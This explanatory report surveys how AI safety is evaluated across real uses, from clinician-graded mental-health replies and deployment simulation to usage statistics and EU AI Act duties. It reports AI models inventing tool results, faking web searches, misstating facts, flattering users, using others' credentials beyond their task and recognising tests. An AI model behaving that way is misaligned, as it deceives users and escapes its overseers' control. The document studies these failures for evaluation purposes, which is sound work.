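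More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI improve ChatGPT's answers, for instance by writing ideal replies or rating the models' replies. They judged that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about serious mental health symptoms. In an automated test on the same subject, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% with the previous GPT-5 to 92% with the updated one. That is 89% fewer failures, but OpenAI estimated a drop of only 65% in real use. The test deliberately contains conversations that are likely to go wrong, so the two figures need not match.

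These results show how well the answers fit OpenAI's definition of a good reply, but not whether the people who received them were safer. Even the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. A developer that knows about a vulnerable group can at least test for that group deliberately, even if few of its members would appear in an ordinary trial.

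Yu and colleagues built a test of this kind for American teenagers. They used a national survey to estimate how common different mental health problems are, and wrote prompts in which a teenager reveals a problem directly, indirectly, through role-play or over several messages. In scenarios about suicide attempts, 12.5% of each model's replies fell below the "Good" standard for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5.

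Most of that difference comes from the number of users, since Yu and colleagues estimate ChatGPT's share of the teenagers at 59% and Claude's at 3%. The rate of poor replies is the better guide to which model is safer for a teenager, and the burden is more useful for deciding where a repair would help the most people. The estimates do not measure how many teenagers came to harm. They depend on assumptions, including how often teenagers ask for help, and on an AI grader that agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items.

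### Recruiting the people who matter

The most direct remedy is to test with people like those who will use the model. The study of medical advice needed only an ordinary chat window, so a developer can do this without a finished product. The study was also fairly cheap, as participants received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, not counting the platform's fees or the researchers' and doctors' time. Collecting the data took less than eight weeks, which a developer hurrying to release a model may find harder to accept than the cost.

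A sample that matches the population is good for estimating an average but poor for studying a small group. In a trial with 600 people using a chatbot and 600 controls, a group that makes up 1% of the population would supply about six people to each arm. If three of the six controls chose correctly and one of the six chatbot users did, the difference could easily be chance. The evaluator would have to deliberately recruit more people from that group and analyse their results separately.

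*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) doubts that developers will test for differences among users out of goodwill alone. It compares AI evaluation with US drug trials, where a 1993 guideline made including women a standing expectation. It also recommends that every benchmark state which languages, legal systems and settings it leaves out.

Ethics also limits who can be recruited. Nobody should give an untested chatbot to suicidal people to find out whether it makes them worse. Bean and colleagues used invented cases to limit the risk to participants, but this left out the fear and urgency that real patients feel. They suggest moving to more realistic conditions only once models do well with invented cases.

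### Simulated users

Simulated users avoid that risk, and a developer can create thousands of them overnight. Bean and colleagues tested how well simulated users work by repeating their experiment with AI models in place of the participants. A model playing the patient received the case, discussed it with one of the three tested models and then answered the same two questions.

The simulated patients did better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition 61% of the time and choosing the right course of action 57% of the time. They were also too alike. For 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Their average results only weakly predicted which cases real people would get right, and did not predict how well real people would name conditions.

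A developer could make simulated patients less uniform by instructing them to forget symptoms or ignore advice. But the developer would need to know which symptoms people tend to forget, and how often. Few researchers have checked predictions about how people behave. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) examined 106 works related to predicting how people respond and found only two that directly tested predictions against people's actual responses. Neither studied language models.

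Using the same underlying model for the simulated user and the tested system creates a further danger. Rauh and colleagues warn that using such models to evaluate each other can amplify the blind spots they share. In a medical test, for example, if the system tends to overlook a symptom, the simulated patient might leave it out too, and the symptom would never come up.

Simulated users are still useful for finding failures. If a chatbot tells a simulated parent to give a child an adult dose, the developer has found a serious failure, even if no real parent would phrase the question that way. A test that finds no failures is much weaker evidence, because real people may fail in ways the simulation doesn't cover.

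### Telling the grader or the model about the user

MLCommons used its three types of user to write prompts, but an evaluator can also describe the user to whoever grades the answers. Kempermann and colleagues did this and found that answers rated safe for a generic user were rated somewhat unsafe for highly vulnerable users. The user profiles can be invented, so nobody has to reveal private information. However, the method depends on suitable profiles, and the study used only three for each level of vulnerability on each topic.

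Better grading doesn't make the answers safer, so the researchers also tested whether telling the model about the user does. They asked ten professionals per topic to rank 14 facts about a person, such as income or debt, by how much each mattered for safe advice. Another 100 people per topic, all regular chatbot users, ranked the same facts by how likely they would be to mention each one. The researchers then added the top one, three or five facts from each ranking to the questions.

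With more facts, scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4 out of 7, still about a point below the scores from a grader who knew nothing about the client. Scores did not differ significantly whether the facts were ranked by what professionals wanted to know or by what people said they would mention. For health questions, the top five facts in the two rankings had 4.5 in common on average.

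This suggests that advising people to mention the most relevant facts would not be enough. But the study used single messages, so the models could not ask follow-up questions as a doctor or financial adviser would. The grader was also given all 14 facts while the model was given at most five, so the grader would identify risks that the model could not. The study did not test whether a model that asked good questions would close the gap, and people may also reveal less in practice than they say they would.

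*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) gives models a user's profile from the start and tests whether they adjust their answers to it. The models generally adjusted poorly, but prompting them to reason step by step about the user improved their results with little loss of helpfulness. Because the test supplies the profile, it can show a developer whether a model makes good use of facts about a person, but not whether the model would obtain those facts on its own.

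### Privacy and the burden on the people studied

A chatbot can learn such facts by asking or by remembering earlier conversations. The person gives up some privacy in exchange for safer advice. The tired parent would probably be happy to give a child's age and weight. Someone in debt might reasonably hesitate to tell a company, particularly if it could also use that information to sell something. A leak may also do more harm to the people most at risk than to anyone else.

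Measuring distress also reduces users' privacy. To estimate how many users show signs of suicidal planning, OpenAI had to use software to search people's conversations for those signs. There is a strong case for doing this, because the company would otherwise know less about a group it estimates at more than a million people, but their conversations are also among the most sensitive.

Recruiting participants from a small group can be just as intrusive. A trial with 600 people on each side needs 1,200 participants. If the group makes up 1% of the population, a recruiter who approached people at random would have to screen about 120,000 to find them. Each would have to answer questions about, say, their mental health, and nearly all would then be turned away. Recruiting through clinics or charities would need far less screening, but it would add to those organisations' work and miss people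 who have never sought help, to whom chatbots may matter most.

Rauh and colleagues point out that grading can also put human raters at risk by exposing them to disturbing material. If several developers each wanted a new trial before every release, they would keep returning to the same small communities. Developers could reduce this burden by sharing a panel of paid participants and publishing what they learn, so that people don't have to describe the same difficult experience to one company after another.

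## Learning the uses from real conversations

After releasing a model, a developer can learn how people use it from records of many of their conversations, instead of having to guess. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish counts of what people ask for. OpenAI has also begun to replay old conversations using new models, to predict how often the new models will misbehave.

### What people ask ChatGPT

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and mid-2025. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI. Software removed personal details from the messages, and a language model then sorted them by topic and purpose, so no researcher read any of them.

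By June 2025 people were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. About 73% of these were unrelated to paid work, up from 53%. Most of that shift came from existing users changing their habits rather than from new users, so a developer could not have detected it just by knowing who had signed up.

Nearly 80% of ChatGPT use fell into three broad categories, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, made up about 29%. Information seeking had grown from 14% to 24%, while writing had fallen from 36% to 24%. Only 4.2% of messages concerned computer programming, and 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection.

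That last figure surprised people because an earlier study of posts on sites such as Reddit and Quora had ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues think the posts were unrepresentative, which seems likely, since few people post about everyday uses such as asking for a recipe. But 1.9% of 2.6 billion messages a day is about 50 million.

These categories describe a message's topic but are a poor guide to its risk. The study counts a message as "seeking information" if the answer should be the same for everyone, and as "practical guidance" if it should depend on the person. A question about the daily limit for a painkiller looks like "seeking information", even though the safe answer depends on who is asking.

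### A mix that changes by the month and the hour

Anthropic's counterpart is the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from its Claude.ai website and a million records from its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. Computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 35% of the Claude.ai conversations.

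That is about eight times the share of coding on ChatGPT. The two companies define their categories differently, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap is too large for definitions alone to explain. If both products ran on the same model, a flaw in its coding ability would affect a much larger share of Claude's users.

The mix of uses also changes quickly. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes this partly to winter holidays at schools and universities and partly to an influx of more casual users. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that educational tasks had earlier grown from 9% of conversations in January 2025 to 15% in November, while coding had fallen from 40% in March to 34% by November.

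Earlier editions each relied on one week of conversations. For the newest edition, published in June 2026, Anthropic sampled conversations continuously, so it could track use by the hour. Personal use rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked for less business correspondence and more emotional support, medical information and investment advice. Requests for sleep advice peaked at around 5 a.m. Just before the American tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

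An evaluator who sampled conversations only from office hours would collect too few of the kinds in which a bad answer does the most harm. A sample from one ordinary week would also miss events such as the tax deadline, when one kind of mistake could suddenly affect many more people.

### People and products missing from the counts

These studies leave out some of the people who matter most to a safety evaluator. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who gave their age as under 18, opted out of having their messages used for training, or used ChatGPT without logging in. They also excluded accounts that OpenAI had banned and conversations that users had deleted. These exclusions mostly protect privacy, but they remove many teenagers and some criminals, and a person in crisis might well delete a conversation about suicide. The study therefore describes ordinary use better than dangerous use.

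It also covers only consumer plans, not the versions of ChatGPT sold to businesses and schools. The Economic Index includes some business use, but only requests that software sends directly to Anthropic. Appel and colleagues found that these requests differed from conversations on the website. Nearly half of the requests involved computing and mathematical tasks, and another 13% involved office administration, such as managing email and processing documents.

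A developer that can see a request may still not know its purpose. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, splits a job into many smaller requests, and the March edition counts these as separate tasks. In June Anthropic acknowledged that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because long jobs carried out by agents now make up more of the work.

Researchers outside these companies can ask people to donate their conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same main title as OpenAI's, does this in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It sorts the donations into the companies' own categories, so readers can compare use in these countries with the companies' overall totals. But donors choose what to share, so this method may also miss the most private conversations.

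### What benchmarks leave untested

Usage data can show whether existing tests match what people do. In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) used a study of more than 18,000 Danish workers to pick out tasks that ChatGPT could help workers do in half the time. They sorted these tasks into six abilities: summarising, technical assistance, reviewing work, structuring data, generating content and retrieving information. They then checked the list against Anthropic's data on more than four million Claude prompts, matching the 100 most common tasks to the abilities by hand.

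They calculated that technical assistance was relevant to 65% of the use they examined and reviewing work to 59%, with many tasks needing both. But they found no benchmarks for reviewing work among those that leading developers reported. In a wider search, they also found no widely used benchmark for reviewing work or for structuring data, such as changing a list of references from one style to another.

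The gap is probably smaller than this suggests. Miller and Tang count correcting faulty software as both technical assistance and reviewing work, and several coding benchmarks test that. The case for a gap is stronger for ordinary text. About two-thirds of writing requests on ChatGPT are for changes to something the user has already written, such as an edit, a critique or a translation. OpenAI's GDPval, with tasks from 44 occupations, came out a month after their paper and covers more everyday work than most of the benchmarks they examined.

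In their data, the 100 most common tasks made up just over half of all prompts, and the top 500 just under 80%. A developer that wrote tests for all 500 would still leave about a fifth of use untested, spread over more than 34,000 other tasks.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer can avoid writing those tests by reusing the conversations themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI published a study of this method, which it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

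1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each one, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
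5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

If a real parent mentioned a child's age only after receiving the adult limit for a painkiller, the developer could check whether the new model corrects the dose, without anyone having to anticipate the situation. A random sample of conversations also contains each use in proportion to how common it is, so the share of bad replies estimates the overall failure rate without a separate estimate of the use distribution.

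Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, a period in which OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Some were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. Another AI model graded the replies.

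### How good the forecasts were

A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The comparison covered nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the difficult prompts.

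Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, which counted as wrong. Without these three cases, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and the prompts 7 out of 10. Counting the ties as failures is fair because a good test should be able to register a change, but the simulation's advantage depends on only a few cases.

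The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were a stricter test. The researchers registered predictions before the model's release in March 2026, but improved the simulation after the release and registered new predictions in April, a day before they first looked at the real results. They therefore couldn't adjust the final forecasts to fit those results. The table shows 6 of the 20 categories.

| Misbehaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies | Real rate for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.2 |
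|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Stating as fact something the model's reasoning suggests is untrue | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

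Some of these forecasts were accurate. The rate of false claims about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. But it underestimated the calculator fault 21-fold. It also did not predict that replies encouraging emotional dependence, which particularly affect vulnerable people, would become more than twice as common.

The simulation also scored slightly worse on average than the simple assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it came closer in 11 of the 20 categories. It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less. A developer can't use that pattern to decide which forecasts to trust, because nobody knows before release which rates will change.

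The simulation gave better estimates than the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories. However, the researchers corrected an error in this comparison after seeing the results, and Williams and colleagues say the finding should not count as confirmed.

The search for new faults has been tested less. The calculator fault first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. This is only one success, and the fault was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they found no new faults in a sample of about 700,000 real conversations. They calculated that they would probably have noticed any fault that occurred in at least 3 of every 100,000 replies. A fault in 2 of every 100,000 replies could have been missed, yet it would occur about 50,000 times a day at ChatGPT's mid-2025 message volume.

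### Changed conversations and imperfect simulation

A forecast can be wrong because people have started having different conversations, or because the simulation does not behave like the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running the simulation a second time after release, using the new model's own conversations instead of the old model's. Let F be the forecast from the old conversations, S the simulated rate from the new ones and R the real rate. Then:

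F / R = (F / S) × (S / R)

F and S come from the same model and simulation, so they differ only because of the conversations. S and R come from the same period of use, so they differ mainly because of the simulation. For example, if F is 10, S is 20 and R is 40, each cause halves the estimate, and the forecast is too low by a factor of four. If R were 10, the two errors would cancel and the forecast would look perfect.

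Most of the largest errors for GPT-5.4 came from imperfect simulation. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the test replies with different software from what runs ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this. This is encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But the result applies to two similar models released a few months apart in the same product, and Williams and colleagues warn that it is not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

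Sampling conversations from the last few weeks, rather than several months, might improve the forecasts by matching future use more closely. The rate of a given fault often varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next. Shifts in use may not explain all of this variation, though, because OpenAI was also changing ChatGPT's instructions during this time.

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on things outside the conversation, such as the files they edit. A developer can't run an unreleased model on real systems, since it might do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model simulate each tool's responses. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

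They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's programming agent. An AI judge saw a real session and a simulated one side by side and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% that guessing would give. A stronger AI judge might still notice differences.

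### Models that recognise a test

Realism matters because a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real conversations. It identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every kind of traditional test, often from clues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, many of them from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It labelled simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones.

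A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily think about being tested while it answers. In traditional tests for misaligned behaviour, the model's written reasoning included discussion of how it was being overseen or graded in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. The rate in simulated conversations was again close to the rate in real use.

Models don't always behave better when they think they are being watched. In December 2026 OpenAI reported that models that often reason about how they are being judged respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. What a model thinks a test is for may partly explain this. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the results could be used to rank models even though they didn't accurately show how often each model respected warnings in real use.

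OpenAI notes that when an agent is tested on a replay of a real conversation, an inconsistency in a simulated tool's response can still reveal that the surroundings are fake. Newer models are better at noticing such inconsistencies, so a simulation that was realistic enough for one model may not be for the next.

### What public conversations can replace

People without access to a developer's private records can download public collections of conversations. The best known is WildChat, whose creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for permission to publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models and compared the results with real rates of misbehaviour.

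Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside researchers would usually also have to grade responses without the new model's reasoning. For dishonesty and similar faults, hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be chance.

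Outsiders can therefore use old public data to estimate roughly which faults are common, and to compare companies whose private records they can't see. The data isn't reliable enough to decide between two similar models. Because WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, it may also work less well for other companies' models.

Newer collections include few conversations with some products. *ShareChat* (2025) gathers public conversations from five chatbots, and one of its analyses uses about 102,000 conversations with ChatGPT but only 946 with Claude.

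Anthropic has tried giving outsiders limited access to private data. In a pilot in spring 2026, three research groups each studied about 250,000 Claude conversations through a tool that showed them only categories and percentages. A group at Stanford found that more than half of the conversations involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo, which a count of topics would not have shown.

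The groups first practised on WildChat, where they could check the tool's answers against the text of the conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's conversations. These mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations.

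### What old conversations cannot contain

Deployment simulation works best for a company that already has a popular product and is about to release a slightly better version, which is also the kind of company that needs it least. A new company has no conversations to replay, and although a company that turns a general chatbot into a product for schools has many, few of them may come from pupils in a classroom.

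The main study also omits much of the use of OpenAI's own products. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex, temporary chats and people who had opted out of sharing their data. For technical reasons, they also excluded conversations with attached files, so a parent's question about an uploaded medicine leaflet would not appear. Their separate experiment with Codex covered only OpenAI's staff, who are not typical users.

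People stop asking a chatbot for things it does badly, so old conversations also lack the uses that a new ability will create. If a new model can now read a blurred photo of a medicine label, parents may start sending such photos, but the old records will contain few of them.

A simulation can also miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest a form of importance sampling, but that works only if the old conversations contain something that could set off the failure.

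Finally, the method tests one reply at a time, in a conversation shaped partly by the old model's replies. Early experiments with several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But a harm that builds up over weeks, such as dependence on a sympathetic chatbot, may not show in any single reply. The grader still can't distinguish a pharmacist from a person in crisis who types the same question.

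### Watching after release

Because forecasts can fail, developers also have to monitor their models in use. Ordinary tests require someone to know in advance what to look for. Anthropic built Clio, which it later opened to outside researchers, to group similar conversations automatically and reveal patterns nobody had thought to look for. Investigators can then follow up signs of deliberate misuse. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model, Published Days Apart* (2026), Anthropic's September 2026 report described cases the company had disrupted since the previous December, in seven categories including surveillance, fraud and weapons development. Because the report covers only cases Anthropic caught, it shows that such misuse happens but not how much of it there is.

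Monitoring comes too late to protect the first people harmed. In its December 2026 account, OpenAI explains that monitors can also miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that changing users and tasks make it hard to compare models. When a safeguard such as a filter stops a dangerous action, the developer doesn't find out what the model would have done next.

OpenAI therefore combines monitoring and simulation with two other methods. One is a fixed set of tests for known faults, which it runs on every new model. Because every model gets the same tasks, OpenAI can easily see whether a fault has come back. However, the tests miss faults that nobody has identified yet, and models may recognise the tests. In 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, partly because no required test measured flattery.

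The other method is adversarial search, in which AI agents with a large computing budget try to make a model misbehave. They change the task, watch how the model responds and adjust their next attempt. They can look for failures that are too rare to turn up in ordinary use, or too dangerous to wait for. OpenAI says these searches have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, and inventing replacements for lost records without telling the user. When a search exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI writes a new test. But like red teaming, adversarial search doesn't measure how often ordinary users will encounter the failures it finds, so the developer still needs a sample of real use.

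## Dividing the evaluation between developers and deployers

No single organisation can test every use of a general-purpose model, but developers and deployers could divide the work. A developer could test whatever stays the same from one use to the next, such as whether the model can help someone build a weapon, and each deployer could test its own application. A company that makes an app for parents knows that its users will ask about medicine doses for children, and a hospital that buys a tool for summarising reports knows which reports it will summarise. If every deployer tested its own application, all applications would be covered even though nobody had a complete list of them.

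### Who is best placed to test what

In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues proposed dividing responsibility according to their three layers of evaluation. In their proposal, developers have the main responsibility for the capability layer because they know most about what they are building and have the most control over it. Companies that build applications are best placed to study human interaction, including whether a product works for different groups. They should also test any technical parts they have changed, such as a filter. Governments, civic groups and other outsiders are often best placed to study effects on society, which can take years to appear. The division isn't strict. For example, independent auditors should also test capabilities, and a deployer's private usage records may help reveal effects on society.

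*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the developer's part "upstream" and the deployer's part "downstream". Upstream testers ask what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Downstream safety is the older discipline. Its engineers start from a hazard in a particular setting, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate, and look for faults that could cause it, such as a sticking valve.

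The same humanoid robot needs different safeguards in a care home and a factory. In the care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can use. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance workers, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

The robot's maker can't choose between these safeguards without knowing the setting, but it can tell both buyers how the robot tends to fail. McDermid and colleagues would like upstream testers to pass on this information. A developer may know, for example, that its model does worse on material unlike its training data, but that is too general to help a carmaker that wants to take a self-driving car from France to Germany. The carmaker needs to know whether German road signs have different meanings or sizes, and whether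 the car will still recognise them in time. McDermid and colleagues say research is still needed on how to turn general weaknesses into specific ones that a deployer can check.

### A motor for an unknown car

ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, lets a supplier develop and test a part before anyone knows which vehicle it will go into. The standard calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down what it assumes about the vehicle, including how reliable the part will need to be, and shows that the part is safe if those assumptions hold. The carmaker then has to check those assumptions against the real vehicle. If one is false, somebody must change the part, change the vehicle or show that the difference doesn't matter.

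McDermid and colleagues think this procedure resembles upstream testing of AI models, but they have found the procedure difficult even for a simple part. One of them advised on a flat motor for electric cars. A carmaker might put one motor at each wheel, put one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels with one or two motors.

The same fault can have different effects in these four layouts. If the only motor in a car cuts out, the car loses power and coasts. If a motor at one wheel cuts out while the motor opposite keeps pulling, the car may swerve. The supplier has to analyse every layout, which McDermid and colleagues consider more complex than analysing one actual design.

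### What the assumptions would be for a chatbot

Suppose a developer has tested a chatbot's answers about medicines and wants other companies to be able to rely on the results. The table below gives some assumptions the developer might state, and how a deployer might check them.

| Assumption behind the developer's tests | How a deployer could check it |
|---|---|
| The patient is an adult | Look for questions about children in a trial |
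| People write in English | Count the languages they use in a trial |
| A pharmacist reads each answer before anyone acts on it | Plant some mistakes and count how many the pharmacists correct |
| The developer's filters are on, and nobody has fine-tuned the model | Inspect the application's settings |
| The model can't place orders or change records | List every tool the application gives it |
| Conversations have at most ten messages | Set a limit |
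| The model is the version that the developer tested | Require notice before any update |

The deployer can make some of these assumptions true, for instance by limiting the length of conversations. Others depend on how people behave. An application may require a pharmacist to approve each answer, but the pharmacist may get into the habit of clicking "approve" without reading. The deployer would not discover this by checking the software's settings.

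The first assumption doesn't hold for an app for parents, so the deployer can't rely on the developer's results for children's doses. It might still be able to use the results for questions about the parents' own medicines. Results with stated assumptions are more useful than an unexplained safety score, because the deployer can see which assumption is false and test there.

However, if each of the seven assumptions can be true or false, there are 128 combinations, many more than with the motor. Testing what happens when each assumption is broken separately might not be enough, because a model could handle long conversations in English and short ones in Welsh, but not long ones in Welsh.

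The developer may also not know which assumptions it is making. A motor's supplier knows from physics that the motor's position matters, but a developer that has only tested single messages might not think to mention conversation length, and a deployer can't check an unwritten assumption.

### Intended purpose in European law

The EU's AI Act also divides responsibility, but under different names. A "provider" is the organisation that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The maker of the app for parents is the provider of a system, while another company may be the provider of the model inside it. The law firm CMS notes that both can have obligations at the same time.

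A provider's duties for a system depend heavily on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that this is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in instructions, advertising and technical documents. A "reasonably foreseeable misuse" falls outside that purpose but results from behaviour the provider could expect. For example, a company that sells a tool for summarising job applications could expect some busy recruiters to reject people based on the summary alone.

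A system's intended purpose decides whether it counts as high-risk and so faces the strictest duties short of a ban. A system can be high-risk because the provider intends it for a listed use, in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement or credit. It can also be high-risk because it is a certain kind of regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment. The provider has to classify the system before release, and according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the classification can apply even if nobody has observed a high-risk use. The law therefore relies on the provider's own description of the system.

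The Commission's draft, published for consultation in May 2026, tries to stop companies from avoiding the strict duties by describing a product as a tool for everything, without mentioning hiring or exams. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's advertising promoted it.

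On this reading, a general chatbot advertised for any task at work would probably be high-risk, because work includes hiring decisions. This gives evaluators a starting point, since they can test the uses that the Act publicly lists as high-risk, though the classification may seem harsh for a product that people mostly use for emails. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

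### When the duties move to another company

Another company can take on a provider's duties by changing what a system is for. Suppose a provider has clearly and consistently excluded hiring from the uses of its chatbot, and a recruitment firm then sells the chatbot as a tool for ranking applicants. The firm has turned a system that wasn't high-risk into one that is, so it becomes the provider, even if it hasn't altered the model. According to the European Commission, a company can also become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system or by substantially modifying one that remains high-risk afterward.

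A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, regardless of the new purpose. As a guide, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

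Few deployers will come near that threshold. If the original training took 10,000 days on one computer, a company could fine-tune the model for 3,000 days on the same computer without crossing it. Much less fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so a company could make a model considerably less safe without taking on the developer's duties for it, although it might have duties for the system it built.

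### The position in late 2026

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. For now, European law therefore imposes more duties on the developers of models than on the companies that put them to high-risk uses, which know the most about those uses.

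One new rule depends less on the intended purpose. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the ban if it intends the system to make such images, or if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get the system to make them and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. A deployer, which under the Act means anyone who uses a system professionally, breaks the ban only by using the system to make such images.

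A provider can test whether its system produces intimate images without consent before it knows who its customers will be, by trying to generate such images and checking whether the safeguards prevent it. Because a model usually can't verify consent, providers that intend a system for intimate images must distribute it in a way that lets them collect proof of consent.

### What developers must assume about use

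The Act places further duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". They can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers who follow it to assess four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large numbers of people or powerful decision-makers. These risks would be serious in almost any application, so they suit upstream testing by the developer.

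Even so, the Code requires developers to consider, when testing a model, the software that others could foreseeably put around it and the computing power it could use. Tests also have to match the expected context of use, for instance by giving the model equivalent tools. A developer can identify that context from the applications that it or others are planning or considering for the new model. It can also look at applications that already use similar models, if it knows about them and can't rule out similar uses of its own model. A developer that knows people have connected comparable models to web browsers should therefore test the new one with a browser.

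Before releasing a model, the developer reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must describe how the developer expects people to use the model and explain the developer's assumptions and uncertainties about that use. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold.

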